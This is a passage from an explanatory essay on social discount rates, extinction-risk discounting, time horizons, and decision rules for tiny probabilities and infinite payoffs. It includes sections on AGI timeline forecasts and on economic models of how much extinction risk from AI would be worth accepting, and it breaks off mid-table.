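Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount for the risk of extinction. The EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero* attributes this approach to Ord's book *The Precipice*. If humanity has a constant chance h of dying out each year, and each year of survival is worth one unit, the expected total value is 1/h.

The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year. As the post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, that implies barely a 90% chance of humanity's surviving a century. It also implies an expected future of 1,000 years.

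If the annual risk h is known, the value of reducing it is easy to calculate. Removing this year's risk gives humanity an extra chance h of a future worth 1/h years, so it adds exactly one year however high the risk is. Permanently halving a risk of 0.1% adds 1,000 years, because it doubles the value of the future from 1,000 years to 2,000.

But nobody knows the rate, and the average of 1/h can be far greater than 1 divided by the average h. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The average rate is about 0.5%, which would give a future of about 200 years. The expected future is half of 100 years plus half of 100,000, or about 50,000 years. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* objected to the post on these grounds. If there is an even chance that humanity will become very safe, its expected future is about half as long as if safety were certain.

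Ord points out that the expected duration of the future can be infinite even when extinction is eventually certain. Suppose the annual extinction rate is constant but equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. Rates between 0.5% and 1% contribute about 69 years to the expected duration. Rates between 0.25% and 0.5% are half as likely but give a future twice as long on average, so they add another 69 years. Each further halving adds the same amount, so the total has no limit.

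This is the problem of the near-zero cost again, with the extinction rate in the denominator.

The expected duration is infinite, but it grows slowly as we count more years. If we count only the first million years, it is about 980 years, and counting the first billion raises it to only 1,670. If we are sure that the rate is at least one in a billion a year, the expected duration is about 1,600 years. Other beliefs about the rate give much longer expected durations. For instance, a 1% chance that the rate is exactly one in a billion a year adds 10 million years by itself.

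The expected number of future years can also be infinite when the extinction rate is known but falls over time. Suppose the chance of extinction is one half in the first year, one third in the second, one quarter in the third, and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, but the expected number of years it survives is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

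Pure time preference rules out all of these cases if each year's benefit has a limit. With δ at 0.5% and at most one unit of benefit a year, no future is worth more than 201 units, whatever the extinction rate. So although discounting for extinction risk is much easier to justify, it can't fully replace pure time preference as a bound.

### What the public thinks about future lives

*Keeping it Real* defends heavy discounting partly by appealing to public opinion. It calls for "democratic" discounting of future lives and argues that people's behaviour shows little evidence that they value later generations.

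The best-known evidence for this comes from a 1994 study by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney. They asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save some lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The typical respondent treated one life now as equal to more than 40 lives a century from now. This implies a discount rate of about 4% a year, well above the 2% rate at which one life now equals seven a century from now.

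The study is weaker evidence of pure time preference than that ratio suggests. Some respondents chose to save lives now because they expected future people to find other ways to save themselves. These respondents were making a prediction about technology, and they may care as much about future people as about those alive today.

Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2003 Shane Frederick compared several ways of asking about future lives and got answers that ranged from heavy discounting to none. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most thought the two were equally bad. A government can't simply take the democratic rate from a survey, because the same public can appear to favour 4% or 0% depending on the question.

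More recent work has not settled the question. Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the evidence for the British government this year, report that good estimates of social preferences are still scarce.

The way people discount future benefits may not produce a finite total. In Cropper and her colleagues' survey, the implied discount rate was about 17% a year over five years but 4% over a century. Psychologists often describe this falling discount rate with weights of 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a constant. These weights shrink so slowly that receiving one unit of benefit a year forever has infinite value.

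Falling discount rates can also make people abandon their own plans. Someone might prefer saving 100 people this year to saving 110 next year, but also prefer saving 110 people in 100 years to saving 100 in 99. If their attitudes stay the same, after 99 years they will want to save the 100 immediately instead. Koopmans's condition about removing the first year rules this out.

### Economists and official rates

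Economists have been more consistent, at least about the overall rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommendation was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. The working-paper version reports a mean of 2.27% and individual answers from 0% to 10%.

They disagreed more about pure time preference. According to an extract in *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. With no other reason to discount, a constant endless benefit has infinite value at a rate of zero, so the most common answer sets no bound. The same benefit is worth 201 times its annual amount at the median rate and 92 times at the mean. Even at the median rate, 61% of the value lies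 more than a century away.

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* suggests that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the ethics behind it. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord discusses comparisons that don't depend on the discount rate. For example, removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction is worth about twice as much as making every future year 0.5% better, at any discount rate for which both totals are finite.

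The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor announced a cut in Britain's official discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in this year's Budget, following Freeman and Groom's review. The components of the old and recommended rates are as follows.

| Component | Old rate | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth of consumption, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
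| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rate before adding risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded up to 2% |
| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The 1% for risk used to cover catastrophes, among other things. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but justify it differently. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well, which makes their benefits less valuable. Projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, are worth more than their average benefit, so Freeman and Groom recommend a total discount rate of only 1.5% for them.

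They also recommend lower rates for later years. On their schedule, £1 now is worth about the same as £13 in a century, compared with £20 on the old schedule. For disaster-related projects, the figure is about £3. Beyond 125 years they would stop using a standard rate, because tiny changes in the assumptions affect the result too much.

These figures are for money, and most of the discount comes from growth and risk. Pure time preference accounts for only half a percentage point, which would make one life now worth about 1.6 lives in a century. But HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a plausible range of 0 to 1%, and CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* argues for zero. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5% based on expert opinion and limited evidence. They also want undiscounted benefits published for long-term projects, so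 that people can debate fairness between generations separately.

The United States has moved the other way. In 2023 its budget office lowered the default discount rate for judging regulations from 3% to 2%, but in February 2025 it withdrew that guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 3% is based on what savers earned, after inflation, on long-term government debt over the previous three decades. Freeman and Groom object that bond yields from 30 years ago reflect what traders expected of the economy then, which is a poor guide to the next 30 years.

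OIRA, the office that reviews US regulations, uses a 7% discount rate to compare their costs and savings in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. At that rate, $1 now is worth as much as $868 in a century. But the rate doesn't measure how much Americans care about their descendants. Bond yields and investment returns depend on what people do with their own money, and someone who demands a 7% return may still think that a child's death in 2126 is as bad as one today.

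### Can prevailing attitudes justify the weight?

Even if surveys did show a stable public preference for heavy discounting, the essay would need to explain why that preference should settle the question. Parfit separated the question of whether a community is right to care less about people in the distant future from the question of whether a government should overrule a majority that does care less. The appeal to democracy bears only on the second question, so voters can't use the majority's preference to decide whether they are right to care less about future people.

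The people who would bear the losses also have no vote. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) quotes the health economist Matthew Taylor, who traces discounting to human nature. Children count down to their birthdays, and adults put off going to the dentist. Because adults who put off the dentist will have the toothache themselves, governments have some reason to respect people's impatience about their own lives, but much less reason to apply it to people born in 2200.

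Governments still have a case for using public attitudes. Officials spend other people's money, and a government that ignored its voters for the sake of unborn generations might soon lose office. Most of the experts in Drupp and colleagues' survey thought that both ethics and observed behaviour should inform the discount rate, although they recommended giving more weight to ethics. This could support a modest official rate even among people who think pure time preference is a mistake.

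It gives much less support to the essay's advice, which is mainly for private donors. A donor doesn't need a majority's permission to help people in the next century, just as they don't need it to fund bed nets in a country most of their neighbours never think about.

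## Restricting the time horizon and the people who count

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later benefits, but never to zero. A time horizon gives full weight to benefits before a chosen date and none to those after it. A restriction to people alive now counts only benefits to people who have already been born, whenever those benefits arrive.

These rules can value the same benefit differently. Suppose a girl born this year will gain something in 2106, when she is 80, and a boy born next year will gain the same thing in 2031. A 20-year horizon includes the boy's benefit and excludes the girl's. Counting only people alive now does the reverse. Discounting at 2% a year includes both, the boy's at 91% of its full value and the girl's at 21%.

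### When a horizon makes the total finite

With a 20-year horizon, the total expected benefit is the sum of 20 annual expected benefits, so it is finite if each of them is finite. If someone plays the St Petersburg gamble this year, the first year's expected benefit is already infinite, so excluding years beyond the horizon does not make the total finite.

Growth can cause the same problem. Suppose machines keep an economy's output at 1 unit a year for eight years, then 2 units a year for four years, then 4 units a year for two years, and so on, with output doubling and the duration halving at each stage. Every stage adds 8 units to the total. The first four stages take 15 years and produce 32 units, but the 16th year contains infinitely many stages, so the total is infinite even within the 20-year horizon. Physical limits would stop such growth in practice, but then those limits, rather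 than the horizon, would make the total finite.

Similarly, restricting who counts to the roughly eight billion people alive today makes the total expected benefit finite only if each person's expected benefit is finite.

### A project that starts paying in year 21

Suppose a project costs 10 now and yields 1 a year for a thousand years, starting in year 21. Its value depends almost entirely on the time horizon.

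| Time horizon | Benefit counted | Benefit/cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0 | 0 |
| 25 years | 5 | 0.5 |
| 30 years | 10 | 1 |
| 60 years | 40 | 4 |
| 100 years | 80 | 8 |
| 1,020 years | 1,000 | 100 |

A rival project that also costs 10 but yields 1 a year for the first 20 years has a ratio of 2 at every horizon in the table. It ranks above the long project if the horizon is shorter than 40 years and below it if the horizon is longer. Someone who favored one of the projects could choose a horizon that puts it first.

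Most planners use a rolling window, which moves forward with the calendar. A year after the project starts, a 20-year window reaches year 21 and includes 1 unit of benefit, although nobody has learned anything new. With discounting at 2% a year, the project's value changes much less, from about 33.6 now to 34.3 a year later.

A time window that moves forward each year can cost a funder money. At the start, a funder with a 20-year window sees no value in the project's future yield and would sell it for 1. Eleven years later, the window covers years 12 to 31, so the funder counts 11 units and would pay 10 to buy the yield back. If it makes both trades, it loses 9 and owns only what it owned at the start.

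Until someone builds the project, its first payment is always 21 years away, which is outside the window, so the funder rejects the project every year.

A fixed date avoids these reversals. But in 2045, a planner who ignores everything after 2046 will have only one year left to plan for, and will see no point in repairing a roof that is due to leak in 2047.

### Why official appraisals stop somewhere

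The 2022 edition of Britain's Green Book suggests a horizon of ten years for many projects and up to 60 for buildings and infrastructure. NICE asks for a period long enough to capture the important differences between treatments, which can be a patient's lifetime. A horizon that matches how long a bridge or a treatment lasts leaves out very few of the costs and benefits.

A time horizon that ends before the benefits do can determine the result of a cost-benefit calculation. In Hamory and colleagues' calculation for deworming, the gain in earnings starts ten years after treatment, so a ten-year horizon would exclude nearly all of it.

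Forecast error is a better reason to set a horizon. With an endless benefit and a discount rate of 2%, raising the growth forecast from 1.9% to 1.99% a year made the total ten times as large. If the calculation stops after 100 years, the same change raises the total by only about 4%. The horizon keeps the answer from depending heavily on a difference in growth that is too small for anyone to forecast.

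But uncertainty about a benefit isn't a reason to value it at zero. Suppose the thousand-year project has a 5% chance each year of ending permanently. Its expected yield is then 6.8, which is less than its cost of 10. If the annual chance is 1%, the expected yield is 81. A 20-year horizon values the project at zero in both cases, so an analyst who uses it can't see that the project is worth its cost in the second case but not in the first.

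### The 20-year window for artificial intelligence

*Keeping it Real* proposes judging investment in artificial intelligence only by what it does for people already alive, through technology that arrives within 20 years. The 20 years end in 2042 if counted from the essay's publication in 2022. If the window rolls forward each year, it now ends in 2046.

In 2022 this restriction left out most of what people hoped for or feared. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey from that year in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059.

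Forecasters now expect much more to happen within the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting world events) predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

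Both median dates fall just outside a window that closes in 2046, but that doesn't make AGI unlikely within the window. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming that it comes this century. Combining these figures gives roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046. If the forecasts stay the same, a rolling window will include the superforecasters' median date starting next year and the experts' starting in 2030.

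The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before.

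The group's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. Last December, its modeled date for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But these disagreements concern dates well inside the window. The survey's later dates may also be too late, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that both experts and superforecasters underestimated the progress of the last 18 months.

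The essay's restriction still excludes future generations, but it no longer excludes the technology that made the stakes look limitless. It also counts benefits beyond 20 years, because someone alive now could use a technology that arrives in 2040 for the rest of their life, which could be very long if the technology is a treatment for ageing.

### How much risk is unlimited consumption worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring. Jones limits how much good consumption can do for each person in a year, but not the time horizon or who counts.

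In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should turn the AI off. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated risk is about one in three. With CRRA utility and η = 2 (Jones writes γ), it comes after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, people should never turn the AI on in either case.

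The other model has a single risk at the start, which everyone either survives or doesn't. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the largest extinction risk that would be worth taking:

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
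| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% follows from the ceiling on utility. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and gives death a utility of zero. With η at 2, a year of life then has a utility of 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however much a person consumes. Giving up a certain 6 for a chance of 7 is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below one in seven, or 14%. In Jones's model, ordinary growth would achieve half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. If η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption.

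The ceiling applies to each year of life, not to the number of years. In the last column, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 30%. The ceiling doesn't limit this gain because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life.

With η at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

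### Superintelligence for people already alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years more. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

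(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x can be as high as 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how long and how good the new lives would be. It would be 33% if superintelligence gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, or 67% if those years were also twice as good. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year, it would be about 44%, because most of the extra years are far in the future and so count for little.

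These figures compare launching now with never launching. People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk, but in Bostrom's basic model about 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's research would cut it by a fifth, to 16%. Waiting that year adds 4% of 1,400 years, or 56 years per person, and loses about 29 years through deaths in the meantime, so it is worthwhile. If the risk is 5% and would fall to 4%, waiting adds 14 years and loses about 34. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 11%. Starting from 20%, research at that rate would bring the risk below that level in three years.

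Bostrom's more detailed models allow for discounting, better lives and the diminishing value of extra years. In these models, it is often best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system. Safety tests can then shorten or lengthen the pause. Bostrom says these results are not policy recommendations, partly because a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military.

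Counting only present people has therefore failed to make AI a modest consideration, which was the hope in *Keeping it Real*. It reduces the number of people who could lose from a disaster, but each of them still has an enormous possible gain. Across eight billion people, that gain totals about 11 trillion years of life.

The total may even be infinite. Suppose the new death rate is equally likely to be anything between zero and 0.14% a year. The rate averages 0.07%, but the expected lifespan is infinite, for the same reason that an uncertain extinction rate can give humanity an infinite expected future.

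Expected lifespan also leaves out things that most people care about. A procedure that killed 97.1% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would raise average lifespan slightly, so the simple model would approve it. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the restriction to present people as one component of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament.

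### What the present generation should pay to avoid disaster

The same restriction can justify a lot of caution. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, such as prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect ten years of these measures to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

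Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

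The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds that fit the evidence about ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would not cover the cost.

The result also depends on how the government values life. Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation at $100,000 per year of life in full health and get $412 billion for all Americans. An 80% share is about $330 billion, less than the cost. But their best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the measures worthwhile for living Americans on either valuation.

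The calculation also puts a limit on spending. At these values, a measure that cuts the risk by another 0.1 points and costs $600 billion is not worth it to living Americans. *Keeping it Real* warns that a cause with infinite stakes can justify spending any amount of money, which is not the case here.

Shulman and Thornley think that arguments based on the interests of future generations demand too much. A government that acted on them might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and to add projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, only as far as living people are willing to pay for them.

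### The case for counting the far future

Political feasibility doesn't determine what matters, and private donors don't have to win elections. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important effects of our biggest decisions are those on the far future, which they take to begin after about a century. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left, and a 20-year window covers 0.01% of that time.

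They compare the best available benefits in the near and far future. For the near future they use bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000. For the far future they need the number of people who might live, and borrow these estimates:

| Scenario | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10^14 |
| It settles the solar system | 10^27 |
| It settles the Milky Way | 10^36 |
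| It settles the Milky Way and creates digital minds | 10^45 |

On the lowest estimate, spending $1 billion on preventing extinction does as much good as spending it on bed nets if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 400 million. That reduction is small, but people could debate it using evidence about, for instance, how many asteroids a new telescope would find.

The larger estimates are harder to use. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected number. The $1 billion would then need to lower the risk by only one part in 4 × 10^26, and nobody could tell whether it had. Here a tiny probability of a huge outcome dominates the decision, and they accept that their argument may depend on how we treat such probabilities. But the argument doesn't need the larger estimates if $1 billion can lower the risk by one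 in 400 million.

Counting future people reverses some conclusions about AI. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. It would then be worth delaying superintelligence for decades to make it slightly safer, even if everyone now alive died of old age in the meantime.

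### The child born next year

A restriction to people alive now also excludes people who will be born soon. Suppose a factory leaks lead into a town's water in 2032, harming a child born in 2025 and another born in 2027. In December 2026, the restriction counts the harm to the older child but ignores the same harm to the younger one. In 2028, it counts both. Because the group of people alive keeps changing, restricting benefits to that group leads to the same reversals as a rolling window.

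The number of people left out grows quickly. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, Americans born after 2025 receive a fifth of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in 2035.

Some philosophers deny that we have any reason to create happy people. This view could explain why extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it, but it gives no reason to ignore a child who will be born whatever we do.

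A milder restriction would count everyone who will exist regardless of our choice, including both children in the lead example. But as Parfit pointed out, large policies affect who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations almost everyone born is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Hardly anyone alive in 2200 would therefore count when we evaluate a climate policy, because few people would exist both with and without it.

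Future people can still count indirectly, because living people care about them. Bostrom notes that an old woman might want superintelligence later for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner for her sake. Living people would pay only a finite amount on behalf of others, so the total stays finite. But this approach makes the value of a child's health in 2032 depend on how much people in 2026 care about it.

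## Restoring comparisons without bounding value

Utility limits, discounting and time horizons change how people should choose in finite cases as well as infinite ones. Other repairs leave the value of every outcome unchanged and instead change how a decision-maker treats small probabilities, how two options are compared, or which numbers can represent an infinite total. These repairs can help with ties, undefined values and domination by tiny probabilities, but they apply to benefits and losses, so none makes a near-zero cost easier to measure.

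### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold in 1777, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within the next day, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000, so people may disregard any probability that small.

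With this threshold, only the first 13 prizes of the St Petersburg gamble count, because the 14th has a probability of 1 in 16,384. Each adds $1, so the gamble is worth $13. The one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 is worth nothing.

But the fact that people ignore a risk doesn't show that they should. Small risks also add up. Someone who faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day for 27 years would have about a 63% chance of dying.

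Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014 and Bradley Monton in 2019. Smith argues that no rule of rational choice can require infinite precision, and he lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary from one decision to the next. As the encyclopedia points out, his rule permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, so someone who pays a fortune to play the St Petersburg gamble doesn't break the rule.

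A simple threshold fails when every outcome is improbable. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, so whichever order turns up had a probability far below any practical threshold. Suppose a vaccine programme has a 50% chance of saving nobody and a 50% chance of saving between 900,000 and 1,100,000 people, with each number in that range equally likely. Each number has a probability of about 1 in 400,000, so a funder using Buffon's threshold ignores every life the programme could save. If the funder groups the same possibilities into one outcome, "about a million lives", the lives count in full.

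### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas repair this with tail discounting, which excludes the extremes of a prospect instead of its improbable outcomes. A payoff is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. Decision-makers compare the expected values of what remains and use the tails only to break ties.

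For the vaccine programme, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes the 40 highest numbers of lives and a small part of the chance of saving nobody. The expected value falls from 500,000 lives to 499,990, however finely the funder describes the outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble is worth about $13.36, and Petrograd is worth $1 more. The Pasadena game has a definite value because tail discounting removes both its tails. Tail discounting therefore deals with ties, undefined values and domination if every outcome is finite, but it does not break ties between different chances of an infinite benefit.

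The drawback is an abrupt change at the threshold. Suppose one project has a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion people, and another has a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of saving one person. The chances are almost equal, but tail discounting gives no weight to the billion people and a little weight to the one person, so it ranks the second project higher. Similarly, it ranks a 0.99 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone as better than a 1.01 in 10,000 risk of killing one person.

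Long shots just above the probability threshold can outweigh certain benefits. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. Beckstead and Thomas see little difference between accepting that bet and accepting one at exactly 1 in 100,000. A vague threshold might reduce the problem, but people would still have to decide roughly where to set it.

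The choice of threshold matters as much as the level of Weitzman's bound did. In the earlier example, where worse collapses in consumption are less likely, the collapses add about 0.2 to expected marginal utility after ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities. Ignoring only the worst 1 in a million raises that to about 22.

Ignoring small probabilities also doesn't resolve a conflict that arises with infinitely many people. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine a hotel whose guests form a red team and a blue team. Each team has a first group of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512, and so on without end. The hotel tosses a coin until it lands heads, and can use the result in two ways:

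- **One team wins.** If heads first comes on toss n, everyone in group n of one team gets a cake. A separate coin chooses the team.
- **Both teams can win.** If heads comes on the first toss, nobody gets a cake. If it first comes on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets one.

Each guest has the same chance of a cake under both plans, so the plans seem equally good for everyone. But the first plan always hands out more cakes: 2 instead of none, 16 instead of 4, or 512 instead of 32. Discounting small chances doesn't remove the conflict, because it affects each guest's chance equally under both plans.

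### Comparing options state by state

Colyvan's method of comparing gambles state by state, known as relative expectation theory, doesn't value either gamble first. It multiplies the difference between the payoffs in each state by the state's probability, then adds up the results. If Petrograd and the St Petersburg gamble use the same coin, the sum is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 + … = 1

and Petrograd is better by 1. The Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by 1 for the same reason. Colyvan's theory can also cope with exceptions. In a variant called Petrogradskij, the player gets 1 unit more than in the St Petersburg gamble unless heads first comes on toss 100, when they get 1 unit less. The sum is still almost exactly 1.

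The theory fails if Petrograd and the St Petersburg gamble use separate coins. Either game can then pay 2 or 3 units while the other pays a million. The possible gains and the possible losses from choosing Petrograd each add up to infinity, so the comparison is undefined, even though each game has the same prizes and probabilities as before. Comparing the Pasadena game with doing nothing also fails, because the differences are the Pasadena game's own payoffs.

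Colyvan's theory also can't rank the Leningradskij game against the Leningrad game, even though Leningradskij looks better. The games differ only in the chance of a free St Petersburg gamble, which is one in four in Leningradskij and one in eight in Leningrad. The theory can't compare them because the difference between them is plus infinity in one state and minus infinity in another.

Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* avoids the problem of separate coins by lining up each option's outcomes from worst to best. The worst half of Petrograd's outcomes pay 3, while the worst half of the St Petersburg gamble's pay 2. The next quarter pay 5 in Petrograd and 4 in St Petersburg, and so on, so Petrograd is better by 1 whichever coins decide the games. For the Pasadena game, Meacham adds a technique from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, which counts only payoffs up to a certain size and keeps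 raising that limit. This makes the game worth about 0.69.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, considers a game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the usual probabilities, and finds it unclear whether this is better or worse than the Pasadena game. Leaving such a pair unranked is much less of a defect than failing to rank Petrograd above the St Petersburg gamble just because the two gambles use different coins.

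### Stochastic dominance and the rest of the world

Stochastic dominance also does not depend on which state produces which payoff. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Petrograd dominates the St Petersburg gamble whether or not the two use the same coin flips, but Petrogradskij does not, because it is only half as likely as the St Petersburg gamble to pay 2^100 or more.

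The table compares the methods, leaving out Easwaran's technique.

| Pair | State by state | Worst to best | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, same coin | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked |
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, separate coins | Not ranked | Ranked | Ranked |
| Petrogradskij and St Petersburg, same coin | Ranked | Ranked | Not ranked |
| Leningradskij and Leningrad | Not ranked | Ranked | Not ranked |
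| Pasadena and nothing | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| One-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 and a certain 1,000 | Gamble better | Gamble better | Not ranked |

Stochastic dominance alone is too weak for ordinary decisions. It allows someone to save one person for certain instead of taking a 99% chance of saving a million, because the certain option has a higher chance of saving at least one person.

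Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that stochastic dominance becomes a much stronger principle for people who care about the total amount of good in the world, because they are uncertain how much good there will be apart from what they do. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. Saving one life for certain raises the total to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen just short. A gamble with a 50% chance of saving three lives can make up a larger shortfall if it succeeds. If the background is uncertain enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level, so it stochastically dominates saving one life for certain.

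Suppose a donor's uncertainty about the number of good lives falls off exponentially on both sides of a central guess, with an average error of a million lives. A chance p of saving y lives then dominates saving one life for certain roughly when

p × (1 − e^(−y/1,000,000)) ≥ 1/1,000,000

A 50% chance of saving three lives passes this test, and so does a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. But the expression in brackets is never more than 1, so a chance below one in a million always fails, however many lives it could save. The donor may therefore either take or decline a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15 lives. If the St Petersburg gamble paid in lives saved, the donor would have to prefer it to saving 20 people for certain, but would not have to prefer it to saving 21.

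Stochastic dominance can limit how much tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate decisions, but the limit depends on the donor's background uncertainty. If the donor's average error is a trillion lives, the probability cut-off falls to about one in a trillion, and the donor has to take the one-in-a-billion gamble. Greaves and MacAskill borrow estimates of future lives that range from 10^14 to 10^45, and someone who takes that whole range seriously would have a far lower cut-off.

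Kosonen's example of the distant planet used the same effect to argue for recklessness. Kosonen could make the uncertainty about the planet as large as the argument needed, whereas Tarsney starts from the uncertainty people already have. People who care only about the difference they make, and not about the world's total value, have no background uncertainty of this kind, so stochastic dominance stays weak for them.

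### Comparing endless futures

Direct comparison can also rank futures whose totals are infinite. Under the overtaking criterion, which requires no discount rate, one stream of benefits is better than another if, after some date, its running total is always higher. Two units a year for ever is better than one unit a year for ever, because its running total is higher from the start.

The criterion can't rank two streams if the lead keeps changing:

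| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
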